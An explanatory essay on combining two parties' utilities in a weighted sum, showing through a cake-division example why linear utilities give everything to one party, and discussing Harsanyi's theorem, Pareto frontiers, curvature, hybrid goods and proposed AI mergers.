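# Weighted sums of utility, all-or-nothing outcomes, and lotteries over whose values rule

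## What does it mean to combine two parties' values in a weighted sum?

When two people, organisations or machines with different aims share resources, they need a way to decide how to use them. One rule from decision theory and welfare economics is to score how well each possible outcome serves each party, multiply each party's score by a fixed weight, add the results and pick the outcome with the highest total. Economists call that total a weighted sum of utilities. A famous theorem supports this rule, but if each party values every additional unit of the resource exactly as much as the last, the rule usually gives everything to one of them. The parties could instead draw lots to decide whose values rule, which gives each a chance of winning but leaves the loser with an outcome that ignores what they care about. They could also negotiate a split without using chance.

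The simplest case has two parties and one good. Alice and Bob jointly own a cake and must agree on how to divide it. Each cares only about the size of their own share, not about the other's share or about an even division for its own sake. The cake stands for any good that can be divided in any proportion, such as money, land or computing time. If Alice gets a share x, between 0 (none of the cake) and 1 (all of it), Bob can get at most 1 − x.

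### Utility as a record of choices

"Utility" here means a number that summarises how someone chooses between gambles, not pleasure. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, used the word this way. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the construction with bananas and coconuts, but cake works equally well. If the whole cake has utility 1 and no cake has utility 0, we can find Alice's utility for half a cake by offering her a choice between half the cake for certain and a gamble that yields the whole cake with probability p and nothing otherwise. When p is very low she takes the half, and when p is close to 1 she takes the gamble. Her utility for the half is the value of p at which she does not mind which she gets. That value might be 0.5, but a more cautious Alice might want a 70 per cent chance of the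 whole cake before she gave up a certain half, and her utility for the half would then be 0.7.

We can also use these numbers to value gambles that nobody has yet offered her. The utility of a gamble is its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For the cautious Alice, a fair coin toss between half a cake and a whole one has a utility of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85, so she should be indifferent between that toss and an 85 per cent chance of the whole cake.

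This works only if her choices are consistent, which four axioms define. Three of them are completeness, transitivity and continuity. Completeness means that she can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry reports that many philosophers do not think rationality requires completeness, although most decision theorists still require that a person could complete an incomplete set of preferences without contradiction.

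The fourth axiom, independence, matters most for Alice and Bob. Under this axiom, mixing the same third possibility into two options, with the same probability, never reverses the preference between them. Suppose Alice prefers two-thirds of the cake for certain to a coin toss for the whole cake. If there is also a fifty per cent risk that the dog eats the cake first, whichever option she picks, her choice is between a one-in-two chance of two-thirds of the cake and a one-in-four chance of all of it. If she obeys independence, she still prefers the chance of two-thirds, because the dog is equally likely to ruin either option.

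Independence implies that if someone is indifferent between outcomes A and B, he finds a coin toss between them exactly as good as A. The toss differs from getting A for certain only in that he gets B instead if the coin lands tails, and he does not mind that substitution.

Real people break the axiom, as the economist John Harsanyi conceded in a footnote to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), where he mentioned a "love of danger" as one cause. He fell back on the preferences that people would show with perfect information and perfect logic.

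### Why the sum needs weights

Setting the whole cake at 1 and no cake at 0 was a convenience. Alice could have used 100 and 20 to describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. If u is a utility function for her, so is a·u + b for any positive a and any b, since both rank every gamble in the same order. Garrabrant (2022) puts the point strongly in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, saying that the preference ordering is the real thing and the numbers are a way of writing it down.

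The choice of units is harmless for Alice on her own, but it matters when we add her utility to Bob's. Suppose the cake can be divided only 70/30 or 40/60, with Alice's percentage given first, and each person's utility is proportional to their share. If a whole cake counts as 1 for Alice and 10 for Bob, the 70/30 division scores 0.7 + 3 = 3.7 and the 40/60 division scores 0.4 + 6 = 6.4, so Bob's favourite wins. If we swap the two scales, the scores become 7.3 and 4.6, and Alice's favourite wins, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

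A weighted sum makes this choice explicit. The group's utility is

W = w_A · u_A + w_B · u_B,

where u_A and u_B are the two parties' utilities and the weights w_A and w_B are fixed numbers, neither of them negative. Multiply Bob's utility by ten and divide his weight by ten, and W stays the same. A weight therefore has no meaning apart from the scale that goes with it, and "equal weights" is an empty phrase until someone has said what a unit of Alice's utility and a unit of Bob's have in common. The zero points do no harm here. Moving one adds the same constant to the score of every outcome, and the ranking stays as it was.

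Garrabrant points out that a single weight also combines two decisions: how much each party counts and how to convert one party's units into the other's. He has some ideas about how to make the first decision but admits he has none about the second.

### Harsanyi's theorem

All this might make adding utilities look like an arbitrary thing to do. Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the main reason for thinking otherwise. It has three premises. Each individual has preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The group, or an observer who judges on its behalf, has preferences that satisfy them too. And the group respects unanimity: if every individual finds one option at least as good as another, so does the group, and if in addition someone strictly prefers it, the group does as well. From these premises it follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals'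 utility functions. A group that ranks outcomes by any other formula must break one of the premises. (Harsanyi's original version of the unanimity condition was weaker and did not exclude negative weights, and he noted that ruling them out takes a further postulate.)

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. To apply it to cake, we have to pretend that Alice and Bob could each have a whole cake at the same time. Let the group's utility be 1 when both have a whole cake and 0 when neither has any. Let w_A be the group's utility when Alice has a whole cake and Bob has nothing, and w_B its utility in the opposite case. Now suppose each gets a slice, worth a to Alice and b to Bob on their own scales. We want to find x, the group's utility when both have their slices.

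Alice and Bob could toss a coin for their slices in two ways. In the joint toss, heads gives both of them their slices and tails gives both of them nothing. In the either-or toss, heads gives only Alice her slice and tails gives only Bob his. Each has a one-in-two chance of a slice in both tosses and cares only about his or her own share, so each is indifferent between the tosses. By the unanimity condition, the group must be indifferent too.

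The group's value for the joint toss is half of x. The either-or toss can leave Alice with her slice and Bob with nothing. By the definition of a, Alice's slice is exactly as good for her as a probability a of a whole cake, and Bob has nothing in either case, so the group must value this outcome at a · w_A. Likewise, it must value Bob's slice alone at b · w_B. The either-or toss is therefore worth half of (a · w_A + b · w_B), and since the two tosses are equally good, x = a · w_A + b · w_B. The group's utility when both have something is thus the weighted sum of their individual utilities.

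Critics who care about fairness dispute the step that treats the two tosses as equally good, because Alice and Bob share the same luck in the joint toss, while the either-or toss always favors one over the other.

Pretending there is a second cake weakens the argument less than one might expect. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that ethical theory can consider merely possible situations, and that other proofs do without the assumption, although the weights may then not be unique.

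### What the theorem leaves open

In the proof, the weight w_A is the value the group assigns to the outcome in which Alice has everything and Bob nothing. If Alice and Bob have not yet agreed on that value, the theorem cannot supply it. Harsanyi acknowledged that his postulates allow other considerations to influence the relative weights. In a separate argument, he imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone and so counts everybody equally. But the observer still needs a common scale to compare being Alice with a slice to being Bob with a slice.

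One could fix the scales by convention. The simplest convention sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1, which for Alice and Bob makes a whole cake count the same whoever eats it. Another rescales each party's utilities so that they have the same spread around their average. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows how this second convention can go wrong. In his example, two parties choose one action each, and both get a utility of 0 if each pursues its own interest. Their utilities already have the same spread, so the convention weights them equally. The pair of actions with the highest sum then gives one party 3 and the other −1, so the second party would do better to refuse the deal. Because a convention that looks even-handed can produce such an agreement, Treutlein prefers to bargain over outcomes directly and work out the weights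 afterwards.

There is also a long dispute about whether the theorem has any bearing on welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that it is only a "representation theorem": it shows that one can write the group's preferences as a sum of certain numbers, but not that those numbers measure how well off anyone is. In reply, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start from an independent utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and prove that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must judge by a weighted variant of the same utilitarian sum. The dispute matters less to Alice and Bob than to someone defending utilitarianism, because Alice and Bob are looking for terms that both can accept and can take each other's preferences as given.

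Ordinary groups rarely set out to become expected-utility maximisers, but two AI systems might. The cryptographer Wei Dai raised this possibility on the SL4 mailing list, a forum for discussing superintelligent machines. In *trade or merge?* (2008), Dai observed that two companies that want to cooperate can either trade, which requires them to bargain and enforce contracts, or merge, which avoids some of that work but leaves them with managers and staff whose interests differ from the owners'. Two AIs could merge more easily. They would build a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their two utility functions, check while building it that it does so, and then hand over all their information and assets. After that, nobody would need supervision. Dai thought that, if this analysis is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent. Within two months he had second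 thoughts. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he pointed out that two rational AIs might refuse every merger into an agent that is rational by the standard theory and yet agree to merge into one that is not.

### Linear utilities and the Pareto frontier

Whether a merger on such terms would suit both sides depends on how each party's utility responds to resources. A party has resource-linear utility if each additional unit raises its utility by the same amount. With the whole cake at 1 and none at 0, this means u_A = x for Alice and u_B = 1 − x for Bob when they waste nothing. Resource-linearity also describes a party's attitude to risk. A resource-linear Alice is indifferent between half the cake for certain and a fair coin toss for all of it, whereas the cautious Alice who wanted a 70 per cent chance is not resource-linear. Few people feel this way about cake or their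 own income. The assumption is more plausible for someone whose project can keep using more resources equally well, like a charity that buys identical doses of a vaccine and can afford to treat only a small share of its patients.

The argument also needs the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no party can gain unless another loses. If Alice and Bob throw a quarter of the cake away, they are not on the frontier, because either could have eaten it without leaving the other with less. The waste is less obvious in another of Treutlein's examples, where one party controls 10 units of a resource and a second party, living elsewhere, controls 5. The first has linear utility and does not mind where anyone spends the units. The second gains less from each additional unit spent in the same place. If both spend everything on themselves, their utilities are 10 and about 3.2. If each instead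 spends about 1.85 units on the second party's aims and the rest on the first party's, their utilities are about 11.3 and 3.8. Both are better off than when they spend everything on themselves, so that outcome was not on the frontier.

With positive weights, the outcome with the highest weighted sum always lies on the frontier, since any change that helped one party and hurt nobody would raise the sum. Conversely, Treutlein notes that every point on the frontier has the highest sum under some set of weights, provided the parties may randomise between their options. But other points may have the same sum under those weights. For a resource-linear Alice and Bob, the frontier is a straight line from the outcome in which she has the whole cake to the outcome in which he has it, so a weighted sum is either highest at one end or equal at every point.

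## Why does a weighted sum of linear utilities give everything to one party?

Only the ratio between the two weights affects how a weighted sum ranks outcomes, so we can make them add up to 1 and write w for Alice's weight and 1 − w for Bob's. If Alice gets a share x of the cake and Bob gets the rest, the group's utility is

W = w · x + (1 − w) · (1 − x),

which simplifies to

W = (1 − w) + (2w − 1) · x.

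The term 1 − w is the same for every division, so it does not affect which division has the highest total. The other term changes with Alice's share, x, at a constant rate of 2w − 1. Moving a crumb from Bob to Alice therefore changes the total by the same amount whether it is the first crumb Bob gives up or the last.

If w is greater than 1/2, the rate is positive. Giving Alice more cake always raises W, so W is highest when she gets all of it. If w is less than 1/2, the rate is negative and Bob gets the whole cake. If w is exactly 1/2, the rate is zero, and W equals 1/2 however they cut the cake. Economists call an optimum at the edge of what is possible a corner solution, and every weight except 1/2 produces one here.

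When utilities are linear in resources, each unit moved from Bob to Alice changes the weighted sum by the same amount. If moving the first unit raises the sum, moving every other unit does too, so Alice gets everything. Most problems of this kind have a stopping point somewhere in the middle. A farmer who spreads fertiliser, for example, gets less extra crop from each further bag, and stops when the extra crop is no longer worth the price of the bag.

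Even a tiny difference between the weights is enough to give one party everything. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that she should count for slightly more, and set w = 0.501. An even split then scores 0.501 × 0.5 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.500, while giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.501. Moving Bob's half to Alice adds 0.2505 to the total for her and subtracts 0.2495 for him, so Bob ends up with nothing for a net gain of 0.001.

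A weight is a rate of exchange between one party's utility and the other's. With linear utilities, it determines which way to move the cake but not how far, so a weight of 0.501 gives Alice the whole cake rather than 50.1 per cent of it. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.501, while giving her 50.1 per cent scores 0.500002, barely more than an even split. Alice would therefore gain nothing by bargaining her weight up to 0.999, but she would lose the whole cake if it slipped to 0.499. If the parties negotiate over weights, all that matters is whose weight is above one half.

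### More than two parties

In a larger group the result is the same, but more people lose. Let n parties have weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, and let them receive shares x₁ to xₙ that also add up to 1. The group's utility is

W = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + … + wₙ · xₙ.

Because the shares add up to 1, W is an average of the weights, with each weight counted in proportion to that party's share of the cake. This average cannot exceed the largest weight, and it equals the largest weight only if the parties with smaller weights get nothing. So W is highest when the party with the largest weight gets the whole cake.

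In a group of ten, one person might have a weight of 0.101 and the other nine about 0.0999 each. An equal division scores 0.100, while giving everything to the person with the largest weight scores 0.101. The gain is 0.001, as it was for Alice and Bob, but nine people now get nothing. If several people tie for the largest weight, any division among them scores the same, and everyone else still gets nothing.

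### The straight frontier

If we plot Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis, the frontier is a straight line from (1, 0), where she has the whole cake, to (0, 1), where he has it. Outcomes with the same value of W also lie on a straight line, because Bob must gain w/(1 − w) units of utility to offset each unit Alice loses. To maximise W, we move this second line away from the origin, keeping its slope fixed, until it is about to leave the set of possible outcomes. The last point it touches is the optimum.

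With w = 0.501, the ruler is about a tenth of a degree steeper than the frontier. Because the frontier is straight, any tilt makes the ruler leave it at one end, in this case (1, 0). If the frontier bulged outwards, as it does when each further slice is worth less than the one before, the ruler could touch it somewhere in the middle, and a small change in tilt would move the point of contact a small distance. On the straight frontier, the point of contact stays at one end until the ruler lies exactly along the frontier and touches every point at once. With the slightest further turn, the contact moves to the other end.

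For three parties, the frontier is a flat triangle, with a different party having everything at each corner. A flat board replaces the ruler and can touch the triangle at one corner, along one edge or across its whole face, so a point inside the triangle is never the only optimum.

### Why a change of units does not help

Since utilities have no natural units, one might suspect that the corner solution comes from an unlucky choice of scale. Suppose that a whole cake counts as 10 for Bob instead of 1. The group's utility becomes

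W = w · x + (1 − w) · 10 · (1 − x),

and each unit of cake that goes to Alice now changes it by w − 10(1 − w), or 11w − 10. That rate is zero when w is 10/11, about 0.909. Above that weight Alice gets everything and below it Bob does. More generally, if a whole cake counts as a for Alice and b for Bob, the tie falls at w = b/(a + b). The new units have moved the tie from one weight to another, but every other weight still leads to a corner. In the picture, the frontier now runs from (1, 0) to (0, 10), which makes it steeper and leaves it straight.

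The conventions that equalise the range or the spread of the parties' utilities do not help either. Alice's utility is x and Bob's is 1 − x, so their ranges and spreads are already equal, and neither convention changes the scales. If Alice and Bob then choose equal weights, as is natural after equalising the scales, they pick the only weights at which all divisions tie, so the sum gives them no basis for choosing one.

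Taking the square root of each person's share would curve the frontier, and the sum of the two square roots is highest at an even split. However, this changes the preferences being added up, not just their units. A square root describes someone who is more cautious than Alice or Bob and values half a cake at about 0.71 of a whole one.

### The tie

Alice and Bob could agree on w = 1/2 and cut the cake down the middle, but the weighted sum doesn't rank that split above any other. Every division of the whole cake scores 0.5, whether Alice gets half, a third, or all of it.

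Any small side benefit breaks the tie and sends the whole cake to one person. Suppose a baker offers Alice a free biscuit if she gets the entire cake, and the biscuit is worth a thousandth of the cake to her. Her utility from getting both is 1.001, so the group's is 0.5005, compared with 0.5 for an even split. A group that maximises the sum must accept the offer. Compared with the even split, Bob loses half a cake, and Alice gains that half and a biscuit. If Bob's aunt then promises him two such biscuits on the same terms, the group's utility from giving him everything is 0.501, and the whole cake goes to him. An outsider can therefore decide who gets the cake by offering one of them a biscuit, as long as nobody offers the other more.

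A tie also requires the weights to be exactly right. If Alice and Bob estimate how their utilities compare, or haggle over the weights, they have no reason to expect exactly 1/2. An error in the third decimal place breaks the tie just as a large one would.

Treutlein found a further difficulty for parties who act separately. In his example, each of two parties can produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, including pairs that harm one party to benefit the other. Together they can reach any pair that adds up to 2, and the natural bargain gives each of them 1. They could carry it out if each produced half a unit for both, or if each produced 2 for himself and −1 for the other. But if one party uses the first method and the other uses the second, the first ends up with −0.5 and the second with 2.5. The first party would have been better off with no deal, which gives both of them 0. Both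 parties have still acted to maximise the equal-weight sum, because all of these choices maximise it.

Treutlein does not expect this to happen often. The symmetrical method is the obvious one, and he thinks it very unlikely that two parties' frontiers would have straight stretches with exactly the same slope. That seems right for parties with separate resources and complicated aims. But Alice and Bob's frontier is straight from end to end, so one of them gets nothing unless there is an exact tie.

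### Three unattractive agreements

In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo used this case to criticise the standard account of how agents combine. On that account, a coalition of expected-utility maximisers is itself an expected-utility maximiser, and by Harsanyi's theorem its utility function is a weighted average of its members'. Ngo imagined that Alice and Bob each value cake linearly and want to merge into one such agent. He pointed out that the merged agent must give Alice all the cake, give Bob all the cake, or be indifferent about who gets it.

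Ngo finds all three unsatisfactory. Neither Alice nor Bob would want the agent that favours the other. The indifferent agent would allocate the cake arbitrarily, and even a tiny incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them.

Bob's objection is hard to answer. The agent that favours Alice gives him nothing, which is the worst he can do anyway, so he loses nothing by refusing to merge, and he gains if refusing leaves him any chance of a slice. The objection to the indifferent agent depends more on circumstances. If nobody outside the partnership can offer incentives and the two of them can watch how the agent breaks ties, it might cut the cake fairly for years. Ngo worries that they would be relying on luck, because nothing the agent was trying to achieve would lead it to divide the cake fairly.

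Ngo traces the problem to the form of the sum. Once Alice and Bob have merged, nothing in the new agent protects their separate interests. They might want it to value fairness between them as well as cake, but a weighted average of their utility functions cannot include a value that neither of them started with. Ngo thinks this makes merging very risky when the parties cannot foresee every choice the new agent will face, as in practice they never can.

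The example is an imperfect guide to real mergers because Alice and Bob have no reason to merge. They are dividing one cake of fixed size, so whatever one gains, the other loses. Two companies or two AI systems would merge because they expected to achieve more together than apart, and their frontier would probably not be a straight line. Ngo's three options are the only ones for parties like Alice and Bob, so how typical those options are depends on how often real parties resemble them.

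### Rationalising an outcome and selecting it

A defender of the weighted sum might reply that each point on the Pareto frontier, including the even split, maximizes the sum under some set of weights, so Alice and Bob need only find the right weights.

The reply confuses two claims. The first is that for any efficient outcome, we can find weights under which no other outcome scores higher. Economists sometimes say that such weights "rationalise" the outcome. The second claim, which is the one Alice and Bob need, is that an agent told to maximise the sum with those weights will choose that outcome.

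*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) begins with the textbook result, which assumes that the set of achievable utilities includes its boundary and is convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. Every efficient outcome then maximises some weighted sum of utilities, provided we allow weights of zero. But inefficient outcomes can also maximise a sum that has a zero weight.

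One of their examples, with its two goods changed to cake and coffee, shows why. Alice cares only about cake. Bob likes both, and his utility is the square root of his share of the cake plus his share of the coffee. If all the weight is on Alice, the sum is highest whenever she has the whole cake, whatever happens to the coffee. Throwing the coffee away gives the same sum as giving it to Bob, although giving it to him would help him without hurting Alice.

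Requiring both weights to be greater than zero rules out that waste, but it also rules out an efficient outcome. When Alice has all the cake and Bob has all the coffee, neither can gain unless the other loses, yet no pair of positive weights makes that outcome the best. The square root rises so steeply near zero that giving Bob his first crumb of cake always adds more to the weighted sum than Alice's loss takes away. Even if Alice's weight is a hundred times Bob's, the sum is highest when he gets one part in 40,000 of the cake.

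Che and colleagues close the gap by maximising in rounds. The first round might give weight only to Alice, which leaves every outcome in which she has the whole cake. The next round gives both people positive weight and chooses among those outcomes, so Bob gets the coffee. They prove that an outcome is efficient if and only if it survives a finite series of such rounds, where no weight is negative and every weight in the last round is positive. The series never needs more rounds than there are parties.

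The published version of the work, Che, Kim and colleagues (2024), *"Near" weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima*, adds a way to do the same thing in a single step, using hyperreal weights. These come from an extended number system that includes positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive number. Such a weight for Bob is too small to take any cake from Alice but large enough to save the coffee. However, the group's ranking no longer satisfies the continuity axiom in full, because some of Alice's gains outweigh any gain of Bob's, however large.

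None of these complications arises when there is only cake and both people value it linearly. Che and colleagues show that every efficient outcome maximizes a weighted sum with ordinary positive weights if each party's utility is made up of straight pieces that never get steeper and the set of options has straight edges. Alice and Bob satisfy both conditions. Alice gets the whole cake when her weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, Bob gets it when the weights are reversed, and every split in between is optimal when the weights are equal.

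So the even split passes the first test but fails the second, because the weights that fit it also fit every other division. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on an even split, while Carol and Dan, who have the same tastes as Alice and Bob, agree that Carol should have 70 per cent. Each couple works out the weights that fit its agreement, and both get 0.5 and 0.5. If each couple then builds an agent that maximises the sum with those weights, the two agents will be identical, even though the agreements were different.

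This is a problem for the AI merger that Wei Dai described, and for Treutlein's approach of bargaining over outcomes first and deriving the weights afterwards. On a straight frontier, every point maximizes the weighted sum under the derived weights, so the weights don't pick out the outcome that the parties chose. They do pick it out on a frontier that curves everywhere, because only one point there maximizes the sum.

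Alice and Bob also can't recover the even split by adding rounds. With equal weights in the first round, every division ties. If the second round also uses equal weights, they all still tie, and if it uses unequal weights, one person gets the whole cake. The same is true of every later round, since each maximises a weighted sum along the same straight line. To guarantee an even split, Alice and Bob have to give their agent something besides weights. They could specify the split in the agreement, or replace the sum with a formula that is highest in the middle of the line, such as the product of their two gains.

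## Under what conditions does the weighted sum divide the resource instead?

Alice and Bob would need neither remedy if each extra slice of cake were worth a little less to them than the one before. As cake moved from Bob to Alice, her gains would shrink and his losses would grow, until moving one more crumb raised her part of the weighted sum by as much as it lowered his. The sum is highest at that point, which usually leaves both of them with some cake. The split depends on the weights and on how fast the value of extra cake falls.

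### How much curvature is enough?

Economists describe that fall with a number called relative curvature, written η (the Greek letter eta). If a person's share grows by 1 per cent, the value of the next crumb falls by about η per cent. η is 0 for a resource-linear person, 0.5 for someone whose utility is the square root of their share, and 1 for someone whose utility is the logarithm of their share. If η is the same for every share size, the next crumb is worth x^(−η) to a person who already has x.

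η also measures caution about gambles. With η = 0.1, Alice would want about a 54 per cent chance of the whole cake before she gave up a guaranteed half. The cautious Alice who held out for 70 per cent has an η just under 0.5.

Suppose both parties have the same η, above zero. At the best division, moving a crumb in either direction leaves the sum unchanged, so

w · x^(−η) = (1 − w) · (1 − x)^(−η).

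Collecting the shares on one side and the weights on the other gives (x/(1 − x))^η = w/(1 − w), and therefore

x/(1 − x) = (w/(1 − w))^(1/η).

The ratio of the shares is the ratio of the weights raised to the power 1/η. If Alice's weight is 0.6, the ratio of the weights is 1.5. At η = 1 the ratio of the shares is also 1.5, and Alice gets 60 per cent. At η = 0.5 it is 1.5 squared, or 2.25, and she gets 69 per cent. At η = 0.1 it is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and she gets 98 per cent. As η falls to zero, her share gradually approaches the corner solution, in which she gets everything.

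Alice's percentage of the cake at three different weights, rounded to one decimal place, is as follows:

| η | w = 0.501 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1 | 60.0 | 90.0 |
| 0.5 | 50.2 | 69.2 | 98.8 |
| 0.1 | 51.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| 0.01 | 59.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.001 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The weights therefore affect how close to linear the parties' utilities must be before one party takes nearly everything. An η of 0.1 keeps Bob from losing nearly all the cake when Alice's weight is 0.501, but leaves him less than a fiftieth of it when her weight is 0.6. A difference in the third decimal place of the weights could make someone lose the whole cake only if the parties' utilities are very nearly linear.

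The formula gives the weaker party a little too much, because it assumes that the first crumb is enormously valuable to someone who has nothing. People who already have cake at home may not value it so highly. Suppose Alice and Bob each have one cake at home, and each has a utility equal to the logarithm of all the cake they own. Bob's first crumb of the shared cake is then worth only twice as much to him as Alice's last crumb is to her. Alice's share comes to 3w − 1, so a weight of 0.6 gets her 80 per cent and a weight of two-thirds gets her everything. If each has ten cakes at home, she gets everything at a weight of about 0.524. With a thousand each, 0.5003 is enough. Their tastes are the same in all three cases, but the shared cake gets smaller relative to what they own, and any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a small enough range.

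The parties' utility functions may also differ in curvature. Suppose Alice's utility is linear in the amount of cake she gets, Bob's is the square root of the amount he gets, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If there is one cake, the sum is highest when Bob gets one-ninth of it, whereas he would get nothing if his utility were also linear. If there are a hundred cakes, Bob still gets only one-ninth of a cake and Alice gets the rest, because any cake beyond that amount adds more to the sum when it goes to her.

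### More than one thing to divide

Two parties with linear utility can both get something if they are dividing several goods and value them differently. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a cake, a pie and a pot of tea, with values scaled so that all three together are worth 1 to each of them. Alice values the cake at 0.6, the pie at 0.3 and the tea at 0.1. Bob values them at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

Because utilities are linear, the weighted sum splits into a separate sum for each good. If Alice's weight is w, she gets all of a good when w times her value for it exceeds (1 − w) times Bob's, and Bob gets all of it when the reverse is true. When her weight is between 1/2 and 5/6, she gets the cake and the pie and Bob gets the tea, which gives them utilities of 0.9 and 0.5. When it is between 1/4 and 1/2, she gets only the cake, and their utilities are 0.6 and 0.8. One person gets everything only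 when Alice's weight is below 1/4 or above 5/6.

Each good still goes entirely to one party, but the frontier now has three straight segments, and the weighted sum can select the corners where they meet. Errors in the weight also matter less. A weight of 0.7 gives the same allocation as 0.6, whereas with a single cake a tiny error near one half could give the whole cake to the other party. The problem remains for the pie, which both parties value equally and which switches from one to the other at exactly w = 1/2. With more goods, the segments get shorter and the frontier looks more like a curve.

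*Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, considers how groups with different moral views might use this kind of trade to divide the resources of space after advanced AI has made everyone vastly richer. Some groups might want habitable planets while others don't care where their resources are, and some might be happy to wait longer than others. They might also differ over risk, since it may be impossible to find out in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. In a shorter Forethought summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill imagines environmentalists keeping the Earth while utilitarians spread joy through other galaxies. Each group gets nearly all of what it wants, even if the utilitarians' values are perfectly linear.

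### Uses that serve both parties

The weighted sum can also favor a compromise with a single resource if some use of it pleases both sides. Suppose one way of using the whole stock gives Alice and Bob each a utility of s, where 1 is what either would get if all of it were used for their own purposes. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, this shared use scores s whatever the weights are, while giving everything to Alice scores w and giving everything to Bob scores 1 − w. The shared use therefore has the highest weighted sum whenever s is greater than the larger weight. If s is 0.8, this holds when Alice's weight is between 0.2 and 0.8.

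Moorhouse and MacAskill call such uses hybrid goods. Their example is a society whose members are both very happy and very wise, which might satisfy both people who value only happiness and people who mainly value wisdom. They doubt that linear views will often allow hybrid goods. A linear view tends to favour whatever produces the most value per unit of resources, and if two views each require something very specific for that, a mixture is likely to be poor by both standards. Superficial similarity between the views doesn't help. Forethought suggests that two people who both care about worship but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

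The gains from a hybrid are also limited. With equal weights and no hybrid, an even split gives each of two parties 0.5, and no shared use can give either more than 1. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that even a nearly perfect hybrid only doubles what two linear parties get, and that a use nearly perfect for a hundred different value systems at once probably doesn't exist.

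That article presents better prospects for goods that many people value a little. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of himself, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Everyone values his own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good and cares nothing for other people's. Acting separately, they all make simulations. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to him, which makes him a thousand times better off.

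In the weighted sum, s is 0.001 here and an equal weight is one in a million, so the shared good wins easily. Someone would need more than a thousand times the average weight for their own favourite use to win instead. All the resources still go to one use, as they did when Alice got the whole cake, but everyone's values count for something. The test is much stricter for two parties, because each would have to value the shared good more than half as much as his own favourite use, which rivals over a cake rarely do.

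Partial agreement can help in a less direct way. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers two parties whose values conflict on one issue and agree on another. The party that cares more about the shared aim is willing to give up some ground on the disputed issue to compensate the other. Alice and Bob can't make this kind of trade because the cake is the only thing at stake between them.

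### Rising costs

Production can curve the frontier even when tastes don't. Suppose Alice and Bob own a sack of flour instead of a cake. Alice likes only lemon cake and Bob only chocolate, and each kind has its own small kitchen. A crowded kitchen wastes flour, so its output rises only with the square root of the flour it gets. Alice and Bob each value every further slice of their cake as much as the last, but the value of further flour falls with η = 0.5, so the earlier formula applies. If Alice's weight is 0.6, her kitchen gets 69 per cent of the flour.

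The example depends on the two parties having separate kitchens. If they ate the same kind of cake from the same oven, costs would still rise with the total amount, but they would again be dividing the baked cake along a straight line. The cost of serving one party has to rise compared with the cost of serving the other.

### Cheaper cake in some worlds

A commenter on Richard Ngo's argument against weighted sums accepted the all-or-nothing result but denied that it is a problem, saying that Ngo doesn't take linear values seriously in his example. If Alice's utility is linear in cake, she doesn't mind gambles, so she would happily give up all her cake in half of all possible worlds to get slightly more than twice as much in the other half. If she and Bob start with equal prospects, they should build an agent that gives all the cake to whichever of them takes fewer resources to satisfy.

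Suppose Alice and Bob have one unit of flour and don't yet know how well it will suit each of them. In half of the possible worlds it makes 1.1 cakes for Alice or 1.0 for Bob, and in the other half the figures are reversed. If they always split the flour evenly, each gets 0.55 of a cake half the time and 0.5 the other half, an average of 0.525. If all the flour goes to whoever can make more cake from it, each has a one-in-two chance of 1.1 cakes, an average of 0.55, which is nearly 5 per cent more.

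This plan maximizes the weighted sum for any w between about 0.476 and 0.524, so the weights don't need to be exact. Flour goes to Alice in her good worlds if 1.1w > 1 − w, and to Bob in his if 1.1(1 − w) > w. Flour in Alice's good worlds and flour in Bob's are effectively two different goods, and each goes to the party with the higher weighted value for it, as the cake and the tea did.

The plan works only if the amount of cake the flour makes for each party varies between worlds. If it made 1.1 cakes for Alice and 1.0 for Bob in every world, the frontier would be a straight line again and one of them would get everything. The commenter accepted that one party would get no cake in many worlds, but thought this fair enough because both expected to gain when they made the agreement. The bargain also suits only parties whose utility is close to linear in cake, because a cautious Bob might well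 refuse to risk half a cake to gain an extra fortieth of a cake on average.

Ngo agreed with all of this as a description of ideal bargaining, but he objected that the approach fails quickly if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Although the resulting difficulties count as messy details in the standard theory, he sees them as hints that the theory is missing something.

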